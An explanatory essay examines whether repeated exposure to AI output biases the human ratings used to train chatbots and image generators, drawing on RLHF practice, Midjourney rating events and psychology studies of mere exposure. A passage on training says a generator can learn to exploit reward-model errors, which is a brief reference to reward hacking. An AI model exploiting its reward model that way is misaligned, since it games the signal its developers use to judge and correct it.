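# Familiarity and mere-exposure effects in human ratings of AI-generated content

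## How ratings of AI output are collected, and why familiarity might bias them

The mere-exposure effect is people's tendency to like something more just because they have encountered it before. It could affect AI because companies train chatbots and image generators on human ratings, and many raters see hundreds or thousands of outputs from the same few models. If repeated viewing makes a style more likeable, the ratings will partly reflect how familiar it is. Training on them could then make the style more common, and so even more familiar. The extent of any bias depends largely on how companies collect and use the ratings.

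Midjourney, which sells an image generator, gathers many of its ratings from its own customers. While preparing version 8 of its model, it opened a voting page. The instructions, titled *V8 Rating Party!*, asked users to pick the more beautiful of two images by personal taste, or press "skip" if unsure. The images came from prompts that other users had typed, and the company warned that they were meant to be plain or even bad. In the notice for round 3, also titled *V8 Rating Party*, Midjourney explained that the previous round had mostly taught the system what was bad and that this one would teach it what was good. The company then used a final round to calibrate personalisation, the feature that fits the generator's output to one user's taste.

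A single user may judge a great many pairs. According to Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards*, a personal profile needs 40 ratings to start and should be fairly stable by 200, though 2,000 will still improve it. *Introducing Personalization!* (2024), from Midjourney's sister product for anime images, Nijijourney, describes an early event at which the developers invited ten people to give about 10,000 ratings each. Three of the resulting styles were identical because two guests had not shown up and the organiser had filled in the quiz three times himself. So at that volume, one person's choices are consistent enough to identify the person. The event could not show whether rating so many images had also changed the organiser's taste.

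The pseudonymous writer gwern rated 5,445 Midjourney comparisons in a week and wrote an irritated account of it. Most of the images looked alike (interiors, food, glossy advertising), and some appeared repeatedly. gwern had to make an effort not to vote for the polished but unimaginative image, especially after many ratings, yet ended the week "even more allergic" to the look of AI images. The account describes both of the reactions at issue, a drift towards the usual style and a growing distaste for it. However, it is one person's comment, and fatigue could explain the drift as well as familiarity could.

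### From choices to a trained model

Chatbot developers work in a similar way, though they more often pay their labellers. In the usual arrangement, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a labeller reads a prompt and two answers, then marks a preference, often on a five- or eight-point scale running from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other. Developers commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer the labeller preferred. A large set of these records is called preference data.

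*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the standard recipe, in which one model produces both of the answers being compared. Lambert reports a working assumption in the field that the best data come from the current family of models, because models differ in their habits and a developer wants judgements about its own model's habits. A labeller may therefore spend weeks reading one model's prose. Lambert's example of a typical contract runs for six weeks, with a new batch of data each week. He lists as an open question whether repetitive labelling shifts the labeller's own preferences.

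Developers know that such records are noisy. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Nvidia asked its vendor to have three to five annotators independently judge each of the 7,118 pairs. Some image projects filter more strictly. The HPSv3 project, which built a model that scores images, admitted only annotators who agreed with professional artists 80% of the time, and trained only on pairs where confidence across annotators exceeded 95%. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) object in *Position* that this discards disagreement, which is where unconventional taste would show up. Even a choice that annotators agree on is a judgement rather than a fact about the output. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people make these judgements under particular instructions and often under time pressure.

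A reward model turns the records into scores. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose answer A has a reward of 1.5 and answer B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, and the model predicts that raters will choose A about 73 times in 100. For each pair in the data, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. In this example, it is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The fitting procedure adjusts the model to minimize the total penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward.

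The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same 73%. It also doesn't distinguish between possible reasons for the difference. A reward gap of 1 might come entirely from the quality of A, or 0.6 of it might come from quality and 0.4 from A looking familiar, and the raters' choices would be the same either way.

In the last step, developers train the generator to produce outputs with high rewards. They do not let it chase reward without limit, since a reward model has errors that a generator can learn to exploit. They subtract a penalty that grows as the generator drifts from a reference model, usually the version from which this stage of training began. The quantity to maximise is

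average reward − β × KL(trained model, reference model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. The best solution has a simple form. The trained model should give each output a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model, multiplied by exp(r/β). Take the same two answers, let β be 0.5, and suppose that the reference model writes A and B equally often. The fully trained model will write A about 7.4 times as often as B, since exp(1/0.5) is 7.4. Among raters the preference for A was less than three to one.

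Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the pairs, using methods such as direct preference optimisation. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, note that these methods capture equivalent preferences from the data. A bias in the choices would affect the generator with or without a separate reward model.

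### House style

Anyone who reads a lot of AI text begins to recognise it. The features that recur across one model's outputs, or across AI outputs in general, make up a house style.

The range of AI output can be very narrow in fiction. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models, using five plain prompts such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. More than half had a lighthouse, and over a quarter had a character named Elias. The models' storytelling is also similar. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) compared human stories with stories that five models wrote from the same premises, and found that the models over-explain their themes and tend to write tidy plots on a single track. A classifier that used only such narrative choices, and not sentence style,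 scored 93.2% on a standard measure of accuracy at telling human from AI fiction.

Punctuation is the feature of AI writing that most readers know. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) counted em dashes in the discussion sections of medical preprints and found a 3.3-fold rise, adjusted for length, in the era of large language models. Russell and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 uses far fewer em dashes, so a reader's sense of AI style can go out of date even while AI's plot habits remain.

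Image generators also produce recurring visual traits. Images with what gwern calls the "Midjourney look" have many colours and a single figure in the centre. The developer Krea, quoted in *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025), found that a scoring model commonly used to choose training images favours blurry backgrounds and overly soft textures. Oily-looking skin often gives away AI-generated portraits, and *PortraitGen* (2026) describes a reward model trained specifically to detect it.

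Part of the look of AI images comes from raters. A prompt leaves most of a picture undecided, so the generator has to fill in the rest. Midjourney says it does this using preferences that generally reflect those of its community, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*. Scores based on such preferences can conflict with other ideas of merit. Guo and colleagues scored Edvard Munch's *The Scream* with HPSv3 and got 5.23, while typical polished AI images can reach 10 to 15.

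### Four things a high rating may reflect

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a collection of preference data that several popular reward models share. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. The answers with lists may have been better, easier to scan, or closer to what people expect a chatbot's answer to look like. The annotators may also have read so many lists that they had come to like them.

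These explanations correspond to quality, processing fluency, typicality and earlier exposure. Exposure is how often the rater has encountered this item or others like it. It can create familiarity, a sense of having encountered something before, even in someone who does not remember doing so. Typicality is how close the item is to the usual examples of its kind. For text, researchers often measure it by the probability that a language model assigns to the words. Processing fluency is the ease with which a person perceives or understands something. Repetition can raise it, but so can short sentences or a sharp photograph with one obvious subject. Quality is the hardest to define. It is how good the output is on whatever the rating is supposed to measure, such as the accuracy of an answer or the beauty of a picture, and people will disagree about it.

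Writers on AI often treat several of these effects as one. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) cite research on mere exposure and fluency, among other findings, to support the hypothesis that annotators favour conventional text, which they call typicality bias. Combining the effects is enough for their purpose, which is to explain why trained models repeat themselves. Deciding whether AI output changes people's taste requires separating the effects, because a rater who had never seen AI text could still prefer typical prose.

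A labeller who has read 200 stories from one model and now rates another about Elias and his lighthouse has had a lot of exposure to that model's writing. The story is typical of the model but very unusual for fiction, since Hamilton and Mimno found "Elias" about 900 times more often in the AI stories than in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. It may be easy to read, and it may be either well made or a dull copy of the previous 200. Someone who has never used a chatbot would read the same text without the earlier exposure. If the two readers rate it differently, neither the story's typicality nor its craft can explain the difference.

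### The argument in five premises

The worry about a feedback loop rests on a chain of claims, and each of them could fail separately.

1. **Repeated exposure raises liking.** A person who meets the same item several times tends to like it more, with no other reason for the change.

2. **The rise extends from repeated items to new items in the same style.** Midjourney does show some images more than once, but a rater mostly sees new pictures that resemble old ones. A liking that attached only to the exact picture would have little effect on a style.

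3. **People who see much AI output undergo this rise and do not tire of the style.** Too much repetition can make liking fall, which psychologists call satiation. Guo and colleagues suspect that taste moves towards the machine, and speak of "reversed alignment", in which users adapt to the preferences that a model encodes. Nijijourney's developers wonder aloud whether personal tastes will converge, now that people can share them, or move apart faster.

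4. **Their ratings therefore contain a familiarity component distinct from quality.** This is awkward to state for images, because Midjourney asks for personal taste, and a liking that came from exposure is still a liking. The premise needs a notion of independent taste, meaning a preference that exposure to the rated outputs did not produce.

5. **Training on those ratings strengthens the familiar features, and the new outputs go back to raters.** The second half describes common practice. In Midjourney's *V8 Alpha* announcement, the company asked users to mark as many of their own version 8 images as possible with "I like this image" or its opposite. Lambert mentions that Meta collected data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages.

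If all five premises hold, a style becomes entrenched, growing stronger over successive rounds of rating and training than its quality justifies. The first three premises are about people, and psychologists can test them without training a model. The fifth is mostly about algorithms and does not depend on where the bias in the ratings came from. A typicality bias that raters had before they started rating could also drive a loop, even if exposure had no effect. Evidence that a house style is growing stronger would therefore not be enough to show that familiarity is the cause.

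## What repeated exposure does to liking

The claim that repetition by itself raises liking goes back to a 1968 monograph by the American psychologist Robert Zajonc. According to Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect*, part of his evidence came from comparing how people evaluate each word in 154 pairs of opposites with how often the word occurs. Favourable words tend to be more common. This is weak evidence by itself, because people may talk more about things they already like.

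Zajonc controlled how often participants saw each item in his experiments, so he could test whether exposure itself affected liking. He used nonsense words, ideographs and photographs of men's faces, which participants had little reason to hold opinions about. Each item appeared 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 25 times before participants rated it. Liking rose with the number of appearances, most steeply over the first few, and then levelled off.

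Psychologists have since found the effect in many settings. Zajonc (2001), in *Mere Exposure*, listed demonstrations across cultures and species, some with stimuli that participants did not know they had seen. Some studies have not found it. One team, whose work The Psychologist reported, found no effect for faces, which were among Zajonc's original materials. The researchers suspected that people hesitate to say they like or dislike someone based on their face, and would be less hesitant to judge a song or a picture.

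### How far the rise goes

In *Exposure and Affect*, Bornstein (1989) pooled the studies from the two decades after Zajonc's monograph and found that the size of the effect depended on many conditions, including the type and complexity of the stimulus, the order of presentation, whether people recognised the item and how long they waited before rating it.

Some of these conditions favour an exposure effect in people who rate AI output, and others work against it. Exposure increases liking more when people see many different items in one session than when they see a single item alone, and a voting page that moves from prompt to prompt provides that variety. However, the psychologist James Cutting (2003) summarises the literature as finding weak effects when people rate soon after exposure and stronger ones after gaps of up to two weeks. A labeller who judges a story seconds after reading the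 last one has had no such gap. The effect is also less certain for pictures, since Bornstein considered the evidence for paintings and drawings inconclusive, as Belke, Leder and Carbon (2015) note in *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*.

Montoya and colleagues asked in 2017 what shape the relationship has. They estimated 268 curves from 81 articles and, as Simply Psychology reports, found an inverted U: liking climbs to a peak and then declines. In mathematical terms, the curves had a positive slope and a negative squared term. If n is the number of exposures,

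change in liking = a × n − b × n²

As an illustration, suppose that n exposures change liking by a × n − b × n² points on a seven-point scale, where a is 0.04 and b is 0.001. Liking then peaks after 20 exposures, 0.4 points above its starting level. It returns to that level after 40 exposures and is 1.2 points below it after 60. Real liking may fall more slowly, and a negative squared term can also describe a curve that only flattens within the range tested. The position of the peak depends on both a and b, and we cannot estimate either for chatbot answers from experiments with ideographs.

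Montoya and colleagues found inverted-U curves for liking with all visual stimuli but not with sounds. The curves were also associated with exposures shorter than 10 seconds or longer than a minute. People usually glance at an image for less than 10 seconds and can take more than a minute to read a long answer, so satiation seems possible in both kinds of rating work. However, the curves were also associated with ratings that people gave after all the exposures, whereas labellers rate items throughout their work.

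The first premise is therefore true only in a narrower form than the argument for a feedback loop needs. A few exposures to something neutral usually raise liking a little, but the raters who matter most to AI companies have had many more than that. Nijijourney's early guests gave about 10,000 ratings each. Whether further exposure raises or lowers such a person's liking depends partly on why liking rises and then falls.

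### Why repetition might work, and why it might stop

The most popular explanation is that people mistake processing fluency for liking. An earlier encounter leaves a trace in memory, so the next one takes less effort, which is mildly pleasant. People have no particular reason to connect this pleasure with having seen the thing before, so they attribute it to the thing itself and conclude that it is attractive. Belke and colleagues describe how psychologists extend this reasoning to symmetry and to typical examples of a category, which are easy to take in without repetition. Clear prose from a chatbot could therefore benefit from fluency on first reading.

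If fluency is responsible, liking should rise and then level off over a long run of similar items, because most of the gain in ease comes early. Recognising the repetition may also limit the rise. Exposure effects are stronger for stimuli that people do not consciously recognise, which makes sense if people discount the pleasant feeling once they know its source. A labeller who thinks "another lighthouse" can attribute the story's ease to repetition.

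Zajonc argued in *Mere Exposure* that neither recognition memory nor perceptual fluency can explain the effect, and he compared it to classical conditioning. In his account, people and animals are wary of new things, even harmless ones. As they encounter something repeatedly and nothing bad happens, they learn to associate it with safety, and their wariness gives way to a mild liking. A related explanation is that uncertainty about what something is makes people uncomfortable, and repetition removes the discomfort.

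On either version, liking should again rise and then level off, since there is only so much wariness or uncertainty to remove. The gain should also be small for anyone who starts out comfortable. This seems to me a poor fit for professional raters, who

 have little left to be wary of by the time they have seen a hundred glossy living rooms.

Only the two-factor account, which goes back to the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, predicts that liking eventually declines. In *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*, van Paasschen, Bacci and Melcher (2015) explain that the viewer first gets used to the stimulus and learns that it poses no threat, which is pleasant. Meanwhile boredom builds up, and with enough repetition it outweighs the pleasure. People learn simple stimuli faster than complex ones, so they should also get bored of them sooner. Raters should likewise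 tire of a run of near-identical outputs sooner than of a varied run.

The accounts make the same predictions for the first few exposures, so experiments with small counts cannot distinguish between them. Their predictions differ over long runs, where the inverted U supports Berlyne's account. But Montoya and colleagues concluded that none of the existing models adequately explains the findings.

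### Impressionists and Thomas Kinkade

Experimenters choose ideographs because they are neutral. AI outputs vary in merit, as paintings do, so research on art is a closer comparison. Cutting studied whether ordinary cultural exposure helps keep famous paintings famous. He assembled 66 pairs of Impressionist pictures, matching each pair by painter, style, subject and approximate date. To estimate how often people might have seen each picture, he and an assistant searched Cornell University's libraries for 20 months and counted 4,232 reproductions in 980 books.

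He then asked 166 undergraduates which picture in each pair they liked better. They chose the more often reproduced one 59% of the time, which is about the usual effect size in mere-exposure research. They said they recognised fewer than 3% of the images, and recognition did not predict preference. The difference between the logarithms of the two reproduction counts did, with a correlation of 0.54. Early encounters count most on a logarithmic scale, so a picture with 10 reproductions has a much bigger advantage over one with 5 than a picture with 110 has over one with 105.

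Typicality did not account for the result. Cutting had another 21 students rate how representative of Impressionist painting each image was. Their ratings correlated with neither the number of reproductions nor the earlier students' preferences.

Quality is a more serious alternative explanation, since publishers may reproduce the better paintings more often. To test this, Cutting first showed 24 of the pairs to 63 schoolchildren aged six to nine, who chose the more reproduced picture only 51% of the time. He reasoned that children have seen little Impressionist art. But they have also had little practice at judging paintings, so their result is also consistent with the adults responding to quality.

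His last experiment is harder to explain away. Over 21 lectures, he showed a class the less reproduced picture of each pair four times and the more reproduced one once, for about two seconds at a time and without comment. At least 12 days after the last slides, 116 students chose the more reproduced picture 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the same pairs in an earlier class that had not seen the slides. If we treat these averages as describing a single pair, the reward gap under the Bradley-Terry formula fell from 0.28 to −0.08. The three extra viewings shifted it by about 0.36, which is more than a third of the gap between the two answers in the earlier worked example.

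The main weakness is that Cutting compared two classes from different years instead of randomly assigning students to see the slides or not. Still, the shift went the predicted way in 41 of the 51 pairs, which a general difference between the classes would not easily produce. The students' judgements of quality may also have mattered. In *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, a later reply to a critic, Cutting explained that he had never denied the role of quality and had left it out because he did not know how to measure it. He claimed that people prefer pictures they have seen more often, other things being equal.

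A group of philosophers doubted that the same would hold for bad paintings.

Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013), in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, compared paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American artist whose glowing landscapes many critics despise, with little-known paintings by the Victorian artist John Everett Millais that had roughly similar subjects and colours. According to *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), 57 students saw some of the paintings more often than others over seven weeks of classes, then rated 60 images on a ten-point scale.

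The more often students had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it. One of the researchers said in the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* that students liked Millais's paintings more after exposure, but the Tennessee announcement mentions no significant change. A small rise that was not statistically significant would fit both accounts.

Meskin and colleagues conclude that the effect of exposure depends on how good the work is. A viewer may not notice at first how garish the colours of a Kinkade painting are or how hackneyed the scene is, but further looks give them a chance to see it. If this is right, repeated viewing would make people better judges of AI-generated content, and a slick but shallow house style would lose votes as raters got to know it. The irritation that gwern felt after a week of Midjourney comparisons would then come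 from having learned to see the style's flaws.

Boredom could also explain the fall in liking, if Kinkade's paintings are simpler than Millais's and people tire of them sooner. This seems somewhat less likely because students at Leeds saw the repeated paintings only four or five times, and Zajonc's participants were still growing to like ideographs more after that many viewings. But the study didn't measure boredom, so boredom remains possible.

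Cutting raised a different objection, that one painter cannot represent all bad art and the finding might therefore apply only to Kinkade. He thought a proper test needed at least two bad artists who gave parallel results and at least two good ones, all from the same period. He still accepted that exposure might work differently for good and bad art.

Selecting bad art for these experiments also risks circularity. Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) suggest in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* that repeated exposure could serve as a rough test of whether a work is bad. They had considered the painter Armen Eloyan for a follow-up study, but dropped him because they came to like his paintings. They chose Kinkade more fairly, relying on critics and their own judgement before they had any results. But if researchers discard supposedly bad art whenever they begin to like it, their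 experiments can no longer show whether bad art benefits from exposure.

### Judging compared with looking

In most of these experiments people looked first and gave their opinions later. Raters of AI output have to form an opinion every time. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images*

 contrasts two lines of research on this point. In studies of mere exposure, people do not evaluate anything during the exposure phase, and liking tends to rise. In studies of aesthetic fatigue, people judge continuously, and their ratings tend to fall as items recur. The paper attributes the conflict to the difference in task. A labeller's working day looks much more like the fatigue studies.

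Judging can also have the opposite effect. Belke and colleagues asked 48 people in Berlin to rate how much they liked ten portraits on a seven-point scale. Five were accessible, by painters such as Leonardo and Manet, and five were challenging, by painters such as Picasso and Baselitz. Half of the participants then rated every portrait on 20 more scales, on matters such as mood and meaning. The other half looked attentively at each portrait 20 times, for 2.9 seconds each time, which matched the first group's average viewing time. Everyone then rated the portraits for liking again.

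Two more groups, in Vienna, took part in follow-up experiments. One saw each portrait 20 times, for only half a second each time, as in a classic mere-exposure study. The other repeated the rating task with a different set of portraits. The table gives average liking before and after among participants who knew less about art.

| Activity between the two liking ratings | Challenging portraits | Accessible portraits |
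|---|---|---|
| Rating on 20 scales | 2.72 → 3.78 | 4.30 → 4.42 |
| Looking for 2.9 seconds, 20 times | 3.00 → 2.90 | 4.02 → 4.22 |
| Looking for half a second, 20 times | 3.06 → 3.27 | 4.04 → 4.30 |
| Rating on 20 scales, different portraits | 2.48 → 3.25 | 4.43 → 4.13 |

Only the two increases for challenging portraits after repeated rating were statistically significant. Belke and colleagues think that the scales made people work at these portraits until they could make some sense of them, and that this was rewarding. Accessible portraits don't require that work. The scales may also have helped more directly by giving people words to describe the pictures. The gain did not carry over to other portraits by the same artists, so greater familiarity with a painter's style does not seem to explain it.

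The evidence against an effect of passive viewing is weaker than the evidence for an effect of rating. Each group in the table had only 11 or 12 people, too few to detect a small change. In the half-second condition, liking rose by about 0.2 points for both kinds of portrait, among people with more and less knowledge of art. None of those increases was significant, but a modest mere-exposure effect would produce similar increases.

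Among participants who knew more about art, liking for challenging portraits rose significantly after 2.9-second viewings (by 0.40 points) but not after repeated rating (by 0.35 points). Belke and colleagues suggest that such viewers interpret paintings without prompting, but the difference between the two increases is slight.

For AI ratings, the details of the task may matter more than the number of items. Scoring an answer separately for accuracy, clarity and depth is similar to the 20-scale exercise, which favoured difficult work, while clicking on the prettier of two images every few seconds is closer to passive viewing. Neither the exercise nor passive viewing significantly raised liking for the accessible portraits, and polished AI images are more like those portraits than like a Baselitz.

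People who return to a work after several days may like it slightly more. van Paasschen and colleagues had 20 art experts and 40 novices rate abstract works and portraits in a laboratory, and then in an Italian museum four to seven days later. Works that participants had already seen scored 3.4 on average, against 3.2 for works they had not seen before. Participants had already rated the familiar works in the laboratory, so rating a work once evidently does not prevent a small gain later. The delay may have helped, since psychologists find weak effects when people give ratings immediately after exposure.

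Experts gave higher ratings than novices for beauty and for how much they wanted a work, but the groups did not differ in how pleasant or arousing they found the art. Half of the novices received a short lesson on abstract art and portraiture before the museum visit, and the lesson had a small effect on their preferences. AI companies also train their labellers with guidelines and worked examples, so a change in a labeller's taste over a six-week contract could come from the instructions as easily as from seeing the outputs.

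## Whether liking spreads from repeated items to a whole style

Most of the experiments described so far measured liking for items that people had already seen. Raters of AI output mostly judge new items that resemble earlier ones, so the feedback argument also depends on its second premise, that liking spreads to new items in the same style.

Psychologists have used artificial grammars, which are sets of hidden rules for ordering letters, to test whether liking spreads from repeated items to a whole style. Each grammar can be drawn as a map of points joined by one-way arrows, with a letter on each arrow. Any route from the entrance to an exit spells a legal string. Under the rules that Gordon and Holyoak (1983) used in *Implicit Learning and Generalization of the "Mere Exposure" Effect*, XXRR and XMVTTRX are legal and XMRX is not. People who have looked at some legal strings can tell new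 legal strings from illegal ones better than chance, even though some say they have learned nothing.

If they also like the new legal strings more, psychologists call the result a structural mere-exposure effect. The strings resemble one another in ways people can pick up without being able to describe. The same is true of a model's outputs. Because the test strings are new, liking for a particular string can't explain the preference.

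### Legal and illegal strings

Gordon and Holyoak showed students 16 legal strings, five times each. One group of 36 only looked at the strings, and another group of 46 tried to memorise them. Both groups then rated how much they liked 24 new strings on a seven-point scale. Half of the new strings were legal. The rest were illegal but closely matched the legal ones in length and letters, and some had only one misplaced letter. The students who had only looked did not yet know there were rules. A third group of 22 rated the same 24 strings without having seen any others.

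| Earlier experience | Liking for new legal strings | Liking for new illegal strings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.54 | 3.67 |
| Looked at legal strings | 4.29 | 3.89 |
| Memorised legal strings | 4.52 | 4.03 |

The students with no earlier experience did not prefer the legal strings, so those strings were not inherently more appealing. Students who had looked at legal strings rated new legal ones 0.75 points higher than the inexperienced group did, and illegal ones 0.22 points higher. Exposure therefore seems to have made letter strings in general more likeable, with an additional increase of about half a point for strings with the right structure. Each group took the test together, so something peculiar to one session might have raised all its ratings, but that would not easily explain why ratings rose more for legal strings than for illegal ones.

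A second experiment measured how far the liking spreads. Forty people looked at grids of 100 blue and orange squares from two families, each built around a random pattern called the standard. Half of the participants saw the standards repeatedly, and the other half saw only altered versions, in which some squares had switched colour. Everyone then rated the standards and new versions with 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the squares switched.

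Liking fell as the patterns differed more from the standard. People who had seen only altered versions liked the standard the first time they saw it as much as people who had seen it many times. Each participant had seen one family 40 times and the other 20 times. The extra exposures raised liking for the standard and for patterns within 5% of it, but made no difference for patterns further from it.

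This gradient matters for preference data because labellers usually compare two answers written by the same model, both in its house style. If exposure raised liking most for answers at the centre of that style, it would give an advantage to whichever answer was more characteristic of the model. If it raised liking equally for every answer in the style, the rise would cancel out of the Bradley-Terry formula, which depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

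Two of Gordon and Holyoak's footnotes make it harder to apply their result to professional raters. In pilot data, the spread of liking disappeared when people rated more than ten patterns, and professional raters rate far more than that. An earlier version with only one standard found no exposure effect. Rating the less familiar patterns may have made them familiar too, which would shrink the differences.

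### Familiar letters and unfamiliar scripts

The symbols also seem to matter. In her dissertation, *Implicit Processes and the Mere Exposure Effect*, Zizak (2002) kept one grammar and changed the symbols that made up the strings. Students copied 20 legal strings three times each, then rated 36 strings on a six-point scale. Unlike the test in Gordon and Holyoak's letter experiment, hers included strings that people had seen before, so she could compare liking for a repeated item with liking for its style.

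| Symbols | Strings copied earlier | New legal strings | New illegal strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| English consonants | 4.04 | 3.99 | 3.56 |
| Keyboard symbols | 4.27 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
| Japanese kana | 3.48 | 3.72 | 3.59 |
| Chinese characters | 3.32 | 3.27 | 3.29 |

When the strings were made of consonants, people liked new strings that followed the same rules about as much as the ones they had copied. With keyboard symbols such as % and #, they preferred only the exact strings they had copied. Exposure did not increase liking for strings in scripts they could not read, even though the group given Chinese characters spent about 45 minutes painting them with calligraphy pens.

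In all four versions, people could still tell legal strings from illegal ones better than chance, though only slightly with the Chinese characters. Recognising a style is therefore separate from liking it, and a labeller could learn to spot a model's prose immediately without liking it any more than before.

Zizak argues that liking spreads to new items only when people already know the elements well. Ordinary prose would meet that condition, and pictures of rooms and faces probably would too. But the four versions also differed in how students copied the strings and in how many took part at once, and each had only 25 to 34 participants. The keyboard result also makes the explanation harder to apply to AI-generated content, since most students see a % sign fairly often.

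Liking may also fail to carry over from one medium to another. Zizak describes work by Whittlesea and Wright, who used repetitive sequences instead of a complex grammar. Liking carried over when they swapped the letters for other letters, but not when they swapped them for patches of colour.

### Spread through mood and the spread of boredom

Exposure can even raise liking for things unrelated to what a person saw. Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc (2000), in *Subliminal Mere Exposure*, flashed either Chinese ideographs or random polygons at students for five milliseconds each, too briefly to make them out. Some students got five pictures five times each, and others got 25 pictures once each. A control group saw no flashes. All 205 students then rated 15 clearly visible pictures from 1 to 5.

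Across the two groups that had seen flashes, pictures from the first phase averaged 3.03. New pictures of the same kind averaged 2.94, not significantly lower, and pictures of the other kind averaged 2.56. Ideographs were the familiar kind for about half of these students and polygons for the rest, so a general preference for one kind can't explain the 0.38 gap between new pictures of the familiar and unfamiliar kinds.

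Repetition also raised ratings of the unrelated pictures, which Monahan and colleagues attribute to mood. In a separate experiment, 74 students chose a face to represent how they felt. Those who had seen pictures flashed repeatedly chose happier faces, averaging 2.75 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.26 for those who had seen each picture once.

A general improvement in mood would inflate scores for single outputs. It should have little effect on a choice between two outputs, because it would make both more appealing. Only extra liking for the familiar kind of output could change which one a rater chooses. Psychologists have not always found that liking spreads from pictures shown too briefly to notice, and raters look at outputs for much longer.

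People may also tire of a whole style, as they do of a single item. In an experiment reported in *Melodic contour supersedes short-term statistical learning in expressive accentuation*, people listened for 15 to 20 minutes to melodies from a very simple artificial grammar. They found the melodies less pleasant as the session went on, and the paper suggests that this was because so many sounded alike.

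Gordon and Holyoak had looked for a similar effect in their grids. Under Berlyne's theory, people who were tired of the standard should have preferred a slightly altered version, but they didn't, even after 40 exposures. The melodies may have been more monotonous than the grids, or the grid session may have been too short for boredom to build up.

### From microscope slides to abstract paintings

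Letter strings and coloured squares are very different from pictures that people might want to look at. *Taste in Art* (Böthig and Hayn-Leichsenring, 2017) describes the experiment closest to the problem of a visual house style. Participants rated abstract paintings, attended one of three randomly assigned lectures, and then rated the same paintings again.

One lecture was about histology, the microscopic study of tissue, and included 41 images of stained specimens. Scientists stain tissue to see its structure, and the colourful results look rather like some abstract art. Another lecture covered the history of abstract art and showed 28 paintings, none of which the participants rated. The third was about the history of a town and had no pictures.

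After the art lecture, ratings rose for nearly every style of painting. After the histology lecture, they rose for only two, action painting and colour field painting, which Böthig and Hayn-Leichsenring consider the most similar to the histology slides. After the town lecture, no style's ratings rose and some fell, perhaps because the participants were bored. Seeing the paintings a second time therefore can't by itself explain the gains in the other groups.

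The researchers also measured statistical properties of the paintings. After the histology lecture, ratings rose more for paintings whose parts resembled the whole and for those whose lines did not favour particular directions. The histology slides had both properties, so liking seems to have spread from the slides to paintings with similar visual features, even though the slides were not made as art.

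The town lecture was a weak comparison because it had no images, so the experiment can't establish whether tissue slides were necessary. An hour of bright coral photographs might have had the same effect on taste for colour field painting. A better comparison would have been a lecture with equally colourful pictures that resembled a different style of painting. The participants also heard an explanation of what they were seeing, and the experiment measured their taste only once after the lecture, so the change may have been brief.

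Other experiments with art suggest that the spread is limited. The gain that Belke and colleagues found for challenging portraits did not extend to other portraits by the same artists. In the experiment by van Paasschen and colleagues, abstract paintings and portraits that people had already seen had an advantage over new ones, so liking had not spread to all such works as completely as it did with Zizak's consonants.

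The second premise of the feedback argument is therefore plausible. Liking spreads to new items when the items are simple and people rate only a few of them. But there is only weak evidence that it spreads across the varied output of an image generator after thousands of ratings, which is the case that matters most to the argument.

### A taste for the average

People may also like a style because it is typical, even if they haven't seen much of it. Psychologists call the most typical or average member of a category its prototype, and people tend to find prototypes attractive. They prefer average faces to most individual faces, and the same goes for birds, cars and watches.

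In *Prototypes Are Attractive Because They Are Easy on the Mind*, Winkielman, Halberstadt and colleagues (2006) tested whether processing fluency explains this. They made two random dot patterns and moved the dots to produce many distorted versions. Sixty-eight students first saw 80 of these versions with the made-up category names "Ack" and "Blub". The students then rated the attractiveness of 120 new versions and finally sorted them into the two categories as fast as they could.

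The more distorted a pattern was, the slower the students sorted it and the less attractive they found it. The correlation between distortion and attractiveness weakened from −0.37 to −0.20 once the researchers accounted for sorting speed, and from −0.80 to −0.62 in a second experiment with patterns based on a square and a diamond. Ease of processing thus explains only part of the appeal of prototypes.

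These experiments do not separate typicality from exposure, however, because the students had seen members of each category before rating any. In a third experiment, 21 students viewed 15 distortions of a dot pattern and then saw the original for the first time. They liked it more than the original of a pattern whose distortions they had not viewed, and sensors on their faces picked up more activity in the muscle used for smiling. Typicality and exposure are closely linked here because a random arrangement of dots is not typical of anything until someone has seen others like it. This is less true of squares, since the students already knew what a square looked like.

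The evidence from faces is divided. *Generalization of mere exposure effects to averaged composite faces* reports that seeing individual faces made people like an unseen blend of those faces more, though ratings of the blend's attractiveness rose in only one of two experiments. The paper raises the possibility that exposure contributes to the appeal of average faces. But Winkielman and colleagues also cite a 2005 paper by Rhodes and colleagues that, according to its title, found this appeal "is not a generalized mere exposure effect".

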